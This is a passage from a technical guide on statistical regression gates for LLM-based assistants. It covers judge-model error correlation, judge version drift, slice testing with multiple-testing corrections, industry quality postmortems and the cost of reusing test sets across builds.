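Adding judges reduces the B term, but the judges tend to be wrong about the same answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Correlated judges lose information in the same way as clustered cases, so the design-effect formula applies to them too. By that formula, the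 nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise that above about 2.6.

The nine judges voting together were right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of questions. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine judges with independent errors.

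Messing found a clearer benefit from panels. When judges scored answers on a scale, agreement with human votes rose from 67.0% with a single judge and prompt to 72.5% with an average of three judges and five prompts. Kohli instead compared the panel with its best member, which a team can identify only with human labels. Kohli's questions were also chosen to include many on which people disagree. A panel is therefore a reasonable protection against picking a bad judge, but a team that has already found a good one may gain little.

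### When the judge changes version

A provider can replace a judge model after a team has carefully calibrated it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and compared older and newer versions of several models. All five version changes shifted the average score by at least 19 points. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered it by 133 points, and moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. Partway through the study, one model became unavailable because its provider had classified it as outdated.

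If a gate stores only the baseline's score and a new judge marks the candidate, the gate will count a shift like this as a change in the assistant. The team should also store the baseline's answers and have the new judge mark them, which costs much less than rerunning an agent. Specifying an exact judge version prevents silent changes while that version remains available, but only 38.8% of the papers Anand audited specified one.

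Teams can also check whether the grader has changed by regularly regrading a fixed set of answers. Sunkavalli calculated that regrading 20 essays would reveal each of the four largest of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the smallest would take about 100 essays. Pass-or-fail verdicts carry less information than scores out of 1,000. If f rose from 2% to 5% and no verdict improved, a sign test would need about 220 good answers to detect the change 80% of the time.

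Asking the same judge several times does not solve this. Sunkavalli found that repeated calls made scores more stable, but on most of the essay sets they were still less accurate than a second trained human's. Averaging does not correct a judge that is consistently too strict.

### What each remedy costs

Exact checks in code, such as the search for planted addresses, are the cheapest remedy to run. If code could grade 30 of the 40 safety cases without false failures, the gate would wrongly block about 18% of builds, instead of 55%, for an assistant that never gave a harmful answer. But someone has to write and maintain the checks, and a search for an exact address will miss a leak that describes where the customer lives.

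Suppose the judge from the first example grades all 40 cases and a person checks each safety failure it reports. The person reads about 113 answers per 100 builds, roughly 79 of which turn out to be safe. The share of builds blocked falls from 68% to about 29%, and every remaining block is due to a harmful answer. The reading takes a modest amount of time, but a merge may have to wait overnight for the reviewer. Review also doesn't catch the harmful answers that the judge passes, which occur in about 6% of builds. Someone would have to read about 650 passed answers on average to find one.

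A second judge is faster than a person. If two judges made independent mistakes, counting a failure only when both report it would cut f from 2% to 0.04%. With the correlation that Kohli measured, f would fall only to about 0.8%, and the share of real failures caught would fall from 85% to about 77%. The gate would still block about 47% of builds, and grading would cost twice as much. Blocking when either judge reports a failure would catch more harmful answers than using one judge, but it would also raise more false alarms.

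Corrected rates are better suited to nightly and release suites, which have enough answers for an average to be informative. They require human labels for answers from each version being compared, and new labels when the judge changes. Reviewing safety blocks produces labels only for answers that the judge failed. These labels show how many of those answers should have passed, but estimating t and f also requires labels for a random sample of the answers the judge passed.

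## Whether an average hides real losses

Even when every verdict is correct, a pass rate shows only the net effect of gains and losses. If a new prompt breaks 12 refund questions and fixes 12 delivery questions, the support assistant's score stays at 92%, and a gate that checks only the average won't detect that customers who want refunds are worse off. A gate can check single cases or slices for such losses, but the fewer results it checks, the harder it is to tell a loss from noise.

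### Gains and losses in three model upgrades

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how much change an average score can hide. They compared three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 public test items: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 prompts that test whether a model follows exact instructions. Each model answered every item 50 times in July and August 2026, and only the model's name changed between requests.

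An item counted as reliably changed if its pass rate moved by at least 20 points and the difference was significant under Fisher's exact test. The test calculates how often chance alone would split the passes and failures between the two models at least as unevenly. To check the procedure, Xu and Wu pooled each item's 100 results, split them at random into two groups of 50 and classified the items again. They did this 1,000 times and found no reliable changes in the shuffled data.

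| Upgrade | Test | Change in average | Items reliably improved | Items reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
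| 5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In the six comparisons where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of items regressed. The 8.3% comes from the instruction test, where the average rose by 1.9 points. The paper's abstract mentions it in the same sentence as a 7.3-point gain, but that gain comes from a different comparison.

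These shares probably miss some real losses. A drop from 45 passes out of 50 to 35 would not have counted as a loss on the instruction test, because the correction for testing 300 items required stronger evidence. But Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were inconsistent. They rejected several well-known benchmarks because too few items had a pass rate between 10% and 90% on any of the three models. A build suite on which most cases always pass would probably show less change. The models also answered one after another over two weeks, so a temporary fault in the service could look like a difference between models, and shuffling the results would not reveal it.

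The instruction test has a strict grader and a loose one that ignores some formatting differences. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. Among 15,000 answers from each model, formatting failures rose from 771 to 1,352, while other wrong answers went from 4,528 to 4,534. Those formatting failures are a real regression if a program has to read the answers, but most may not matter if a customer reads them. A team has to decide which grader matches its product before it can learn much from the average or any part of it.

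### Blocking on every case that flips

When each version is run only once, a gate can't guard against hidden losses by blocking every candidate that fails a case the baseline passed, because this happens too often by chance. Sheng and Lu (2026) call such a case a negative flip in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. A case that passes 90% of the time goes from pass to fail in 9% (0.9 × 0.1) of comparisons between identical systems. For the support assistant, about 10 cases flip this way whenever the gate reruns an unchanged build.

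Single runs also miss real losses. If a case's pass rate falls from 90% to 60%, the chance of seeing it go from pass to fail is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%.

Xu and Wu measured both errors by picking one of the 50 results at random for each model and item. Their full data contained 202 reliable regressions across the nine comparisons. In the single results, 87 of these flipped from pass to fail, 105 did not change, and 10 flipped from fail to pass. Of the 175 flips from pass to fail in the single results, 88 were not reliable regressions, including 8 on items that had improved.

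An earlier study of small open models, Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026), reached a similar conclusion with ten runs per question. It covered 2,000 exam questions and two upgrades, from Llama 3 to 3.1 and from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Llama's average rose by 1.6 points; it did better on 11.0% of questions and worse on 10.3%. Qwen's rose by 2.8 points, with better results on 15.3% of questions and worse results on 12.7%. Llama did worse in physics and Qwen in law, while both improved in the other three subjects.

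Cacioli compared the Llama results with single runs at temperature zero. The single runs showed no change on 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. They flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 (25%) of those had not reliably changed. Cacioli's abstract misreports this as single runs flagging 25% of unchanged questions, and Xu and Wu repeat the error. The 83 questions are only about 5% of the roughly 1,570 unchanged ones.

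The 42% is also less certain than it looks, because Cacioli's standard for a reliable change is low. By the stated threshold, two more correct answers in ten are enough. The threshold is this low because the method applies one standard error to all questions, and that error is small when more than half of the questions were always answered correctly or always answered wrongly. If two versions each get a question right half the time, their scores on it will still differ by at least two in ten in about half of all comparisons. Some of the "missed" changes were therefore probably noise. The single runs also used a different temperature from the repeated ones.

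Repeating Xu and Wu's procedure on the assistant's 200 cases would take 20,000 answers, far too many for each build. Rerunning only the cases that flip and comparing them with the baseline's stored results would take fewer. Suppose the baseline has passed a case in each of its last 100 nightly runs and the candidate fails it twice in a row. If the versions were equally reliable on that case, two failures among the 102 runs would both be the candidate's only once in 5,151 times. This is strong evidence of a regression, even after allowing for the 200 cases. The method works only for cases with a long, steady record, and it misses a regression if the case happens to pass on the first run.

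Sheng and Lu looked for measures that predict which answers an upgrade will break, so that a team could send those requests to a person or back to the old model. No single measure worked best across tasks and upgrades. The new model's confidence was the strongest predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, adding a measure of how far the two versions' word probabilities had diverged helped more often. Combining several measures rarely improved on the best one. The method needs access to the model's internal numbers, which closed models don't provide. It also learned from single runs, so some of the losses it predicts may not last.

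### What slices can detect

A slice has more results than a single case and is more specific than the whole suite. Suppose a nightly suite has 1,000 cases in ten equal slices. The next table compares one test on the whole suite with a separate test on each slice, at a false-alarm rate of 5% for the whole suite and 0.5% for each slice. It assumes that 10% of verdicts change, or 30% in a badly affected slice.

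| True loss | Whole-suite test detects it | At least one slice test detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points in one slice, none elsewhere | about 57% | about 88% |
| 2 points in every slice | about 64% | about 23% |

The average falls by 2 points in both rows. Testing slices is better than testing the average at finding a concentrated loss but much worse at finding a loss spread across the suite, so it works as a supplement.

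Teams usually define slices by topic, language or type of customer, but Chishti and colleagues define them by what could go wrong in deployment. In their small trial, database and authentication code held up fairly well across Claude versions, while tasks with structured output drifted. One version wrote JavaScript where the others wrote Python, and another wrapped its output in extra metadata. An average over all the prompts would not have shown which tasks had drifted. Safety-labelled cases are also a slice, but they have a stricter rule.

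*CASPER* automates the choice of slices for agents that repair software. It reads the logs of the baseline's runs and measures, for example, whether the agent edited the same files as the known correct repair and how much it switched between stages such as exploring, editing and testing. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly combines and alters the best groupings found so far, then forms slices of similar cases that the baseline mostly passes or mostly fails. After a change, the tool runs a few cases from each slice on the new version, estimates which slices have regressed and tests those first. This found regressed slices earlier than a random order did, on every dataset and with every testing budget tried. However, random order is easy to beat, and the comparison doesn't show whether the tool would do better than slices a team had chosen by hand. The tool also needs a separate program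 to read the logs of each type of agent.

Defining slices by the baseline's results can create false alarms. If a team made a slice of the 184 cases the support assistant's baseline had passed, an unchanged build would fail about 10 of them, and the slice would appear to drop by more than 5 points. The same effect appears in Cacioli's data. Among the Llama questions that the old version got right at least eight times in ten, leaving out those both versions always got right, the new version did reliably worse on 105 and reliably better on none. A team that groups cases by past results should run the baseline again before comparing.

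Very small slices cause a different problem. On the knowledge test, the average on four military science questions fell by 27.5 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, then rose by 16 points with Sol. With 200 answers from each model, these changes are too large to be answer noise, so performance on those four questions did change. But four questions are very weak evidence of performance in military science as a whole. On the 180 science questions, by contrast, no upgrade moved the average by more than 0.6 points.

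### Correcting for many alarms

If a gate tests ten independent slices and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A rule that blocks the build when it detects a drop in any slice therefore needs a correction for multiple tests, but a rule that requires every slice to pass a non-inferiority test does not.

Suppose a nightly suite has five slices of 200 cases, and the candidate loses 32 cases and gains 32, leaving the average unchanged. Each slice's p-value in the table is the chance of a sign-test result at least as bad if the candidate were no worse on that slice. The Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections both sort the slices by p-value and set a different limit for each position in the list.

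| Slice | Lost | Gained | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 8 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Billing | 9 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Account access | 8 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Delivery | 5 | 2 | 0.227 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Order tracking | 2 | 28 | over 0.99 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Holm's limits are 5% divided by 5, then by 4, 3, 2 and 1. The procedure works down the list and stops at the first slice whose p-value is above its limit, so it flags only refunds and billing. It keeps the chance of flagging even one healthy slice below 5%.

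The Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 1/5 of 5%, then 2/5, and so on. The procedure finds the last slice that meets its limit and flags that slice and every slice above it. Here, it flags refunds, billing and account access. On average, no more than 5% of the slices it flags will be false alarms. Xu and Wu used this correction for their items. With 300 items, Holm's strictest limit would have been 0.00017.

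For a gate that blocks when any slice is flagged, Holm gives the same decision as dividing 5% by the number of slices, because both compare the smallest p-value with that threshold. Holm's advantage is that it can list more of the affected slices for the developer. Benjamini–Hochberg blocks somewhat more often when several slices have moderate losses, but if the slices are independent, it still blocks a build in which no slice has changed no more than 5% of the time. Once a real loss has blocked the build, the only harm in also listing an unaffected slice is the time spent investigating it, so the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg correction is reasonable here.

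Either correction makes losses harder to detect. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a slice needs about 730 cases to detect a 4-point drop 80% of the time, so ten slices need about 7,300. The whole suite needs about 380 cases to detect a 4-point drop in the average.

If the support assistant's 200 cases were split into ten slices of 20, a sign test at 0.5% would need at least 8 losses to flag a slice, even with no gains. Without the correction, it would need 5. At that size, the uncorrected tests would block an unchanged build only about 1% of the time, because they can detect almost nothing. A team with 200 cases would do better to test two or three slices that matter to it.

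### Losses that users noticed first

Several AI companies have described losses that reached users while their own measurements looked normal. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces poor answers in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. One bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, and later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server.

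Anthropic wrote that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the average could have fallen by at most 0.8 points, even if every misrouted request failed. With the noise assumed for the support assistant, detecting a fall of that size 80% of the time would take about 9,700 cases. Comparing server types would have taken far fewer, but someone would have had to think of splitting the results that way. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems.

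A month later, OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the team had seen no immediate evidence of a problem in its main product metrics. It ran evaluations separately on each type of hardware, found slightly worse results on some older machines and removed those machines. It also found that accuracy fell as the agent repeatedly summarized a long conversation to save space, and that a bug affecting under 0.25% of sessions could make the agent switch languages mid-sentence. The team found no single large fault to explain a steady decline, so some complaints may have had other causes.

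Averages can hide high usage as well as failures. Xu and Wu cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux that the team looked at average and median usage before launching GPT-5.6 Sol and missed cases where usage was much higher.

The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 involved both missing test cases and losses confined to one part of the results. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes caused the problems, and each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. One was a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Breaking down the test results could reveal this bug only if the suite included such a session. Internal use was a poor substitute because, as InfoQ reports, staff were using different builds from customers.

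Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression from the instruction to be less wordy. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the system prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed the 3% drop. If that set had ten equally weighted evaluations and the other nine had not changed, the average would have fallen by only 0.3%. Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans to gradually release changes that might reduce quality, so that a loss its tests miss reaches fewer users.

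## Using the same suite for every build

The error rates given so far apply to one candidate, tested once on cases that played no part in its design. A build gate tests hundreds of candidates on the same cases. Errors add up as the number of builds grows, and would even if every build had a fresh suite. Developers also see the verdicts and learn from them, so later candidates may do better on these cases than on what customers ask.

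### How errors add up over many builds

If a gate blocks 5% of harmless changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 harmless builds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At one harmless build per working day, or about 250 a year, the team can expect 12 or 13 false alarms a year.

Repeated checks of a judge have the same problem. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared methods for detecting changes in a judge, using data streams in which nothing had changed. An ordinary significance test, repeated on a moving window, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A test designed to stay valid under repeated checking raised a false alarm on only 3%.

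A team could bring the chance of a false alarm over 20 builds back to 5% by testing each build at the 0.25% level. This usually isn't worth doing for a detected-drop rule. On 200 cases, with 10% of verdicts changing, it would reduce the chance of catching a 4-point drop from 56% to about 15%. A false alarm takes up some of a developer's time, but few teams need to go a whole month without one.

The case for limiting the total is stronger when the error is releasing a worse version. A non-inferiority rule has a 5% chance of passing a candidate that is worse by exactly the margin, so if the gate tests 20 such candidates, there is again a 64% chance that at least one passes. But harmless candidates can't cause this error, so if 5 of every 100 changes are that bad, the gate releases a bad one about once every 400 builds.

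Zhang and colleagues suggest fixing a total error rate in advance and dividing it among releases. Nobody knows how many releases there will be, so the shares have to shrink. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) does this for robot control software, with fresh data for each test. When a test approves a new version, its share passes to the next test. Without this recycling, the shares soon become tiny. If build t gets 1/(t(t + 1)) of a 5% total, the first build is tested at 2.5% and the tenth at about 0.05%.

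### How developers adapt to a suite

Suppose a candidate is truly 4 points worse, and each time the gate blocks it, the developer rewords the prompt without fixing the fault. A detected-drop rule on 200 cases passes the first attempt 44% of the time. If the results were independent, at least one of three attempts would pass about 83% of the time. The real figure would be somewhat lower because all three attempts use the same cases.

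Reading the failed answers can make the score less reliable still. The support assistant's candidate fails 24 of its 200 cases. Suppose the developer adds eight instructions to the prompt, each of which fixes one failed case and nothing else. The score rises from 88% to 92%, but customers still get good answers 88% of the time. Running the suite ten more times would only confirm the 92%, so the team needs new cases to see the difference.

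This can happen without anyone cheating. Developers are supposed to fix the failures that a test reveals, and many of those fixes will also help customers, but the suite's score can't show which ones do.

### Test conditions in ease.ml/ci

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built what they believed was the first continuous integration system for machine learning, and reuse of the test set was central to its design. A team writes a condition using three quantities: n, the new model's accuracy; o, the old model's accuracy; and d, the share of predictions that differ between them. For example,

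n − o > 0.02 +/- 0.01

requires the new model to be 2 points more accurate, measured to within 1 point. A measured gain above 3 points meets the condition and a gain below 1 point fails it. Anything in between is "unknown", and the team chooses in advance what happens then. In the mode called "fp-free" (free of false positives), the system rejects unknown results, which guards against false passes. In "fn-free" mode it accepts them, which guards against false blocks. These modes resemble the non-inferiority and detected-drop rules, and a team could write a 5-point margin as n − o > −0.05.

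The team also states how many builds the test set must serve. The system calculates how many test cases that requires, counts the builds, and raises an alarm when the set has been used for that many. Someone then supplies a new set, and the developers can use the old one for development.

### Why showing the verdict takes more cases

The calculation starts from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent cases (n now being the number of cases), the chance that the measured pass rate exceeds the true rate by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). To keep that chance below δ, a single build needs

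n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

If the gate tests H builds and the developers never see the verdicts, the candidates don't depend on the test set. The chance of an error on any build is at most the sum of the separate chances (this is called the union bound), so it is enough to allow each build δ/H:

n = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²).

If developers do see each verdict, the second candidate may depend on whether the first passed, so there are two possible second candidates, four possible third ones, and so on. Over H builds, that makes fewer than 2^H possible candidates in all. The system doesn't know which of them the developers will write, so it makes the guarantee hold for every one by allowing each δ/2^H:

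n = (H ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²).

The published example checks that accuracy is above 80% over 32 builds, with δ = 0.0001, so H ln 2 is 22.18 and ln(1/δ) is 9.21. Dividing their sum by 0.005 gives 6,279 cases for a 5-point tolerance. A 1-point tolerance needs 156,955 cases because the divisor falls to 0.0002.

| Use of the test set | Cases, 5-point tolerance | Cases, 1-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|
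| One build | 1,843 | 46,052 |
| 32 builds, verdicts withheld | 2,536 | 63,381 |
| 32 builds, verdicts shown | 6,279 | 156,955 |
| 32 builds, a fresh set for each | about 81,000 | about 2 million |

Reusing one set requires far fewer test cases than collecting 32 sets, even when developers see every verdict. But when they do, the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of builds, and accepting a higher error rate reduces it only slightly. Raising δ from 0.01% to 5% cuts the 6,279 cases to about 5,000. With the support assistant's 200 cases and δ at 5%, the formula guarantees a single score to within about 9 points, but scores over 32 visible verdicts only to within about 25 points, which is too wide a margin to be useful.

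Comparing two versions takes even more cases if the system estimates each accuracy separately, about 642,000 at a 1-point tolerance. Renggli and colleagues cut this to 67,000 for models that differ on no more than 10% of predictions, because the difference between their scores then varies less. People also need to label only the cases where the predictions differ, about 2,200 per build. Labeling only those cases works well for a classifier, because its changed predictions are easy to spot. A support assistant may word every answer differently without making any of them better or worse, so a person or a program has to grade them all.

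In a trial on eight successive versions of an emotion classifier, 5,509 test items were enough for a tolerance of 2 points when verdicts were withheld and 2.2 points when they were shown. The developer would have wanted the last version accepted, but under all three conditions tried, the version before it would have been kept, which was consistent with the accuracies on the hidden test data.

More detailed feedback requires even more cases. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, describe a related system that returns one of five signals instead of a pass or fail. For ten versions, a 1-point tolerance and 99% confidence, it needs 108,000 cases, compared with 38,000 if the versions did not depend on the signals. By the same reasoning, no suite is large enough for a gate that tells developers which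 cases failed, because each added case doubles the number of possible messages. Most build gates do tell developers this, so they have no such guarantee.

### A hundred candidates on one test

In one simulation by Zhang and colleagues, all 100 candidates were harmful, with a true loss of 0.0205 against a tolerance of 0.02. Each passed a non-inferiority test at the 5% level on 2,048 observations a little under 4% of the time, but accepting any candidate that passed let a harmful one through in 97.5% of trials. Testing each candidate at 0.05% (5% divided by 100) cut that share to 3.0%. Choosing one candidate on separate development data and testing only that one also kept the error rate within the 5% target.

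The losses in this simulation were barely over the limit. If each candidate had lost 0.03 instead, the uncorrected search would have released a candidate in less than 1% of trials. Trying many candidates mainly lets through those whose losses are slightly over the limit, unless the suite is small and its results are noisy.

The simulation also drew new observations for every candidate, so it shows the effect of taking many chances but not the effect of learning from feedback. On a real suite, a hundred similar prompts would tend to pass and fail together, which gives fewer separate chances, but a developer who reads the failures can do better than chance.

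### How much harm reuse does in practice

The ease.ml/ci guarantee has to hold even for a developer who is trying to beat the hidden test. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps*, call this worst-case assumption the method's main limitation. Ordinary development seems to cause much less overfitting to the test. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, cite new versions of image-recognition tests on which models' absolute accuracy shifted but their relative progress largely held. They also cite a review of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting from repeated submissions.

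One explanation is that competitors respond mainly to clear improvements on the best score so far, so they learn little from most submissions. Allouah and Duchi show that this protection can weaken when a test reports several scores, because many more submissions can be the best on at least one of them. They attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions each. When the feedback covered separate tasks, the attacker's final entry came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials. This happened in 49% of trials when the feedback covered only the overall score. These were deliberate attacks, and the paper does not establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development. A gate that reports every slice also gives developers this kind of detailed feedback.

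*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in an automated search. For 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes at a time to a program that classifies land by forest cover. Each rule for accepting changes reused one set of 2,000 cases, and 50,000 held-out cases showed whether the accepted changes were real improvements.

| Rule for accepting a change | Changes accepted per run | False improvements, 30 runs | True final gain | Gain overstated by |
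|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest measured gain | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points | 0.43 points |
| Paired test at 5%, uncorrected | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Same test, 5% split equally over all 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE, the proposed rule | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

REUSE returns only the decision to the search and, like ease.ml/ci, divides its error budget among the possible histories. It gives early rounds a larger share, so it accepted more than the equal split did. The paper's main result is a fall in the share of false improvements from as much as 20.7% to zero, but the plain paired test had already reduced it to about 2%. Accepting the largest measured gain let through 75 false improvements, but they did little lasting harm, since the final program was as good as the one from REUSE.

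*SAGE* (2026) likewise found that when agents rewrite their own skills, a paired test helps most on tasks where the usual rule of keeping any version with a higher average score lets in the most regressions.

REUSE would not suit the support assistant's quick suite. If 19 builds had already passed, the twentieth would have to gain at least 22 cases and lose none, but the baseline fails only 16. The rule is for accepting proven improvements on large test sets, whereas a regression gate has to let harmless edits through.

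### Hidden suites, fresh cases and limits on retries

Most teams can't write 6,000 cases a month, but they can hide some cases from developers. Developers can run the quick suite and read its failures, while a private suite checks each release and shows them only whether it passed. Hubis and colleagues encrypt the test set so that only the people who label it can read it, and report the difference between the scores on the encrypted and open sets. If the assistant improves on the quick suite but not on the private one, the developers have probably fitted the prompt to the quick suite. But with 200 cases in each suite, a 4-point gap between the two improvements is only about 1.3 standard errors, so the private suite should be larger.

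The drawback is that developers can't fix a fault if they are told only that the build failed. If the team reveals the failed cases and replaces only those, the suite becomes easier. If answers never varied, the candidate that passed 176 of 200 cases would pass the same 176 again plus about 21 of the 24 replacements, raising its score from 88% to nearly 99% with no change to the assistant. Replacing the whole private suite, or a random part of it, is safer.

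Using fresh cases on a schedule, such as every month or every 30 builds, limits how much anyone can learn about the suite. If the cases come from recent conversations, they also reflect changes in what customers ask, which ease.ml/ci does not handle. The baseline has to run on the new cases too, or a harder batch will look like a regression.

The system also has a schedule that needs fewer test cases, which replaces the test set as soon as the verdict changes. If developers have seen only failures, there is only one possible history of results, so 32 builds need 2,536 cases instead of 6,279. Most builds pass a regression gate, so there the team would replace the set after the first blocked build. Even if every build were harmless, a 5% false-alarm rate would use up a set every 20 builds on average.

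The same reasoning can be used to limit retries. If a team allows three versions of a change and tests each at a 1.67% significance level, the chance of passing a harmful one stays below 5%, provided the developer hasn't seen the suite before and it shows only whether each version passed. With 200 cases and a 5-point margin, this stricter level lowers a harmless build's chance of passing a non-inferiority test on one attempt from 72% to 54%. When a developer reruns an unchanged build, the gate should average all the runs rather than keep the last one.

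### Past failures that stay in the suite

Many software teams hold the opposite view, that a test for a known fault should never leave the suite. The risk-based framework for regulated software, for instance, turns testers' successful attacks into permanent cases. If the assistant once gave out a customer's address, developers' familiarity with that case is a poor reason to retire it.

The two views concern different kinds of suite. A case built from a past failure checks whether that failure has come back. Developers are meant to know the case and make it pass, and reusing it for every build doesn't change what a pass means. A sampled suite estimates how often the assistant will satisfy customers, and the estimate is sound only if nobody has tuned the prompt to those cases. If a team combines both kinds in one suite, a single pass rate is misleading, because it climbs toward 100% as developers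 fix old failures, regardless of how well the assistant handles new requests.

A permanent test case can mislead if developers fix only its exact wording. For example, if they instruct the model never to reveal the address of the customer named in the test, the system will always pass that case but other customers' addresses will remain unprotected. The team can keep the original case visible to everyone and add variants with other names and phrasings to the private suite. Permanent cases should still change when the product does, because a refund test based on last year's policy will block correct builds.

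When the team retires a private suite, it gives the cases to the developers so they can study the failures. The team can then add any case that reveals a real fault to the permanent cases.
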